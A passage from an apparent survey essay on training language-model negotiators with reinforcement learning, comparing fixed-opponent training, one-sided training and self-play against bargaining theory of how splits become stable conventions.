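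This explanation fits the 14-billion seller, which earned more overall by closing more deals. It does not fully fit the 8-billion buyer. After imitation, that buyer captured about 28 per cent of the available gain against GPT-4.1, counting failed deals as zero. After reinforcement learning, it took 20 per cent of the gain in the deals it made, so it would have captured no more than 20 per cent overall even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the payoff that this part of the reward measures. The other parts of the reward, which favour valid commands and consistent offers, may have contributed, as may the difficulty of learning from long negotiations.

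Bergemann and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 fixed throughout to give the trained model a stable target and to stop the two models from adapting to each other in harmful ways. This choice is sensible, but it removes the equilibrium selection problem, because GPT-4.1's behavior determines the trained model's best reply and the trained model's mistakes cannot change that behavior.

Two other projects train only one side. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters against a language-model seller whose behaviour they regulated. The buyer began to open with aggressive prices, then reached a deadlock, and later learned to persuade. Only the buyer could end the deadlock by learning. If both sides had been learning, the seller might have given way first, and the split could have been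 different. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller that negotiates privately with several buyers who have different budgets.

### When both sides keep learning

In self-play, both players can change during training. Wang and colleagues, whose work on collapsing self-play came up earlier, trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion weights this way. In their negotiation game, two players with private valuations trade five kinds of resources. Training lasted 400 steps, with 128 samples per step.

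*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses a related method to train models to reconcile conflicting values. The learner negotiates with a frozen copy of its current policy, and failed negotiations earn zero. Each training iteration uses a new copy, so the partner changes along with the learner.

Such pairs still differ from two separate learners because both roles come from the same weights. Suppose two agents share a policy and divide ten units evenly. An update that favours sellers could raise the seller's demand to seven and lower the buyer's to three at the same time, so the pair would move to the new split without any failed deals. Two agents with separate weights would normally go through a period of failed deals first, and the lost payoffs from those failures keep a convention stable. Self-play may therefore switch between splits far more easily than the theory of rare mistakes predicts.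 This is an inference from how self-play works, and nobody has yet measured it in these experiments.

Agents can also learn without any change to their weights. In *NegotiationGym* (2025), a simulated environment, agents use feedback on their performance to revise their strategies between negotiations. Bargaining between two such agents, each with its own record and a private valuation, would resemble adaptive play with hidden types. The experiments with fixed weights include only parts of this design. Ashery and colleagues' agents remember past meetings but have no private valuations. In the tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, agents have private reservation prices, but they start each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones.
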